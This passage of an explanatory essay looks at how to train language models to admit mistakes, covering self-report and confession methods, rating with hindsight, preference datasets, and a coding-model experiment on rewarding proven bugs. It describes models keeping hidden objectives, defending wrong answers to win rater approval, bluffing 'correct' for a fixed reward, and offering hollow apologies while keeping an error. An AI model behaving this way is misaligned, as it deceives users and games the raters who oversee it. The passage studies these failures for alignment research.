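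The same summary covers self-report fine-tuning, another 2025 method, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. After this training, the models also admitted to hidden objectives that researchers had given them. If that result holds up, training models to admit small mistakes could make them more open about larger things.

A low false negative rate isn't enough, because a model could achieve one by confessing to everything. Yang and Jia measure both recall, the share of wrong answers that a model takes back, and precision, the share of its retractions that were warranted. To reward precision, a developer needs a judge who can tell whether each confession is true, so raters who can't check are still a problem.

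The confession is also separate from the conversation, so a model could defend Deledda to the user, win approval for a confident answer, and then admit the error where the user never sees it. This helps a developer who monitors confessions, but ratings of the visible reply would still favour defending the wrong answer whenever few raters notice the error.

*Split Personality Training* also warns that honesty training could in theory make a model worse at ordinary work if it changes the weights used for that work. Its method puts the honest persona in a small add-on and switches it off while the model produces its main answer. Training the persona therefore can't change the main answer, which protects the model's abilities but also keeps the honesty from spreading to what users read.

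### Rating with hindsight or with help

A developer could instead wait until the outcome is known before asking for the rating. Every rater would then know about the error, and in the simple model conceding would clearly win. No published experiment seems to have tested this on concessions. The nearest evidence comes from Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing game, where people who learned the truth turned against confident advisers who had been wrong.

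The method only works for questions with an outcome. The database check in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* is a quick version, since a program can immediately verify whether the agent booked the right thing. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and the result may have little to do with the advice.

Giving raters the right answer has much the same effect without the wait. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) did this for a model judge choosing between two tutors' replies to a student. One version of the judge's instructions included the correct solution and asked for the reply that best dealt with the student's mistake. In Hsee's terms, the solution makes correctness easy to judge without a comparison, so it should matter less whether replies are scored alone or side by side. But somebody must already have the answer,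 and raters need most help with questions that nobody on the project can answer. A critique written by another model could help with those questions, but it would also pass on that model's mistakes.

Information may not be enough if raters have no reason to care about it. In another of Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' experiments, 80 people made the same choice between a false answer and an admission of ignorance, then judged whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true. A wrong judgment meant a 30-second wait. They still picked the false answer 68.25% of the time. The same requirement had a larger effect when people chose between an ordinary reply and one that marked its true and false statements. The share choosing the ordinary reply was 60.1% without the check and 51% with it, though different people took part each time.

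Developers can also choose the winning response without raters, but only for questions with an answer key. *Aligning Large Language Models for Faithful Integrity Against Opposing Argument* (2025) built a preference dataset from 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer when the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer when it was wrong. The candidate replies included a steadfast defence and a slight concession. Developers can use data like these to reward a model for defending right answers and conceding wrong ones.

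### Concessions for show and concessions of right answers

Any format that rewards admissions encourages models to produce text that looks like an admission. Alnasser and colleagues' model judge had the same trouble as their human coders. It recognised apologies almost perfectly but agreed only moderately with an expert on what had happened to the original claim. A model trained on such a judge's ratings could be rewarded for saying "I'm sorry for the confusion" while still naming Deledda.

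The judge matched human experts more often when the question was simpler. Among replies on which two experts agreed, it matched them 44.9% of the time when it had to label the model's claim as kept, softened, dropped or replaced. Merging the four labels into keeping and dropping raised this to 85.2%.

A model may also learn to concede answers that were right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured a similar effect by training two small coding models to say whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, because tests can't prove that a program works. Answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input and a program confirmed that the function failed on it. Calling a buggy function correct resembles defending the answer "Deledda" to a rater who can't check it, and finding the bug resembles conceding with evidence.

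Their starting point is the ratio between the two expected payments:

$$\frac{\text{chance the evidence holds up} \times \text{payment for a proven bug}}{\text{payment for saying "correct"}}.$$

When the ratio was above 1, no run ended with the model bluffing nearly every time, while most runs well below 1 did. Raising the ratio to reward honesty even more eventually made the models worse at recognising correct programs. At a ratio of 2, the two models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs, about the same as before training (80% and 74%). At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% and called the rest buggy. They had partly learned to say "buggy" whatever the program, because training on one kind of program also shifted their verdicts on the other.

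The mix of examples mattered even more. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model only on buggy programs, the share of correct programs it recognised fell from 80% to zero within 30 training steps. A developer who rewarded concessions using only conversations in which the model had been wrong would run the same risk. The training would also need conversations in which the model correctly names Lagerlöf and should stand firm when the user insists on Deledda.

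The reward also has to depend on whether the admission is true. In other experiments, on logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a checked reward with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random and had the same average value at the start. In nine matched pairs with a ratio below 1, all nine lottery runs ended up bluffing, while five of the nine checked runs stayed honest or recovered. Under the checker, the models got better at proving their verdicts, so honesty earned more reward as training went on. Raters who reward any contrite reply are more like the lottery, because they give a model no extra reward for finding its real mistakes.
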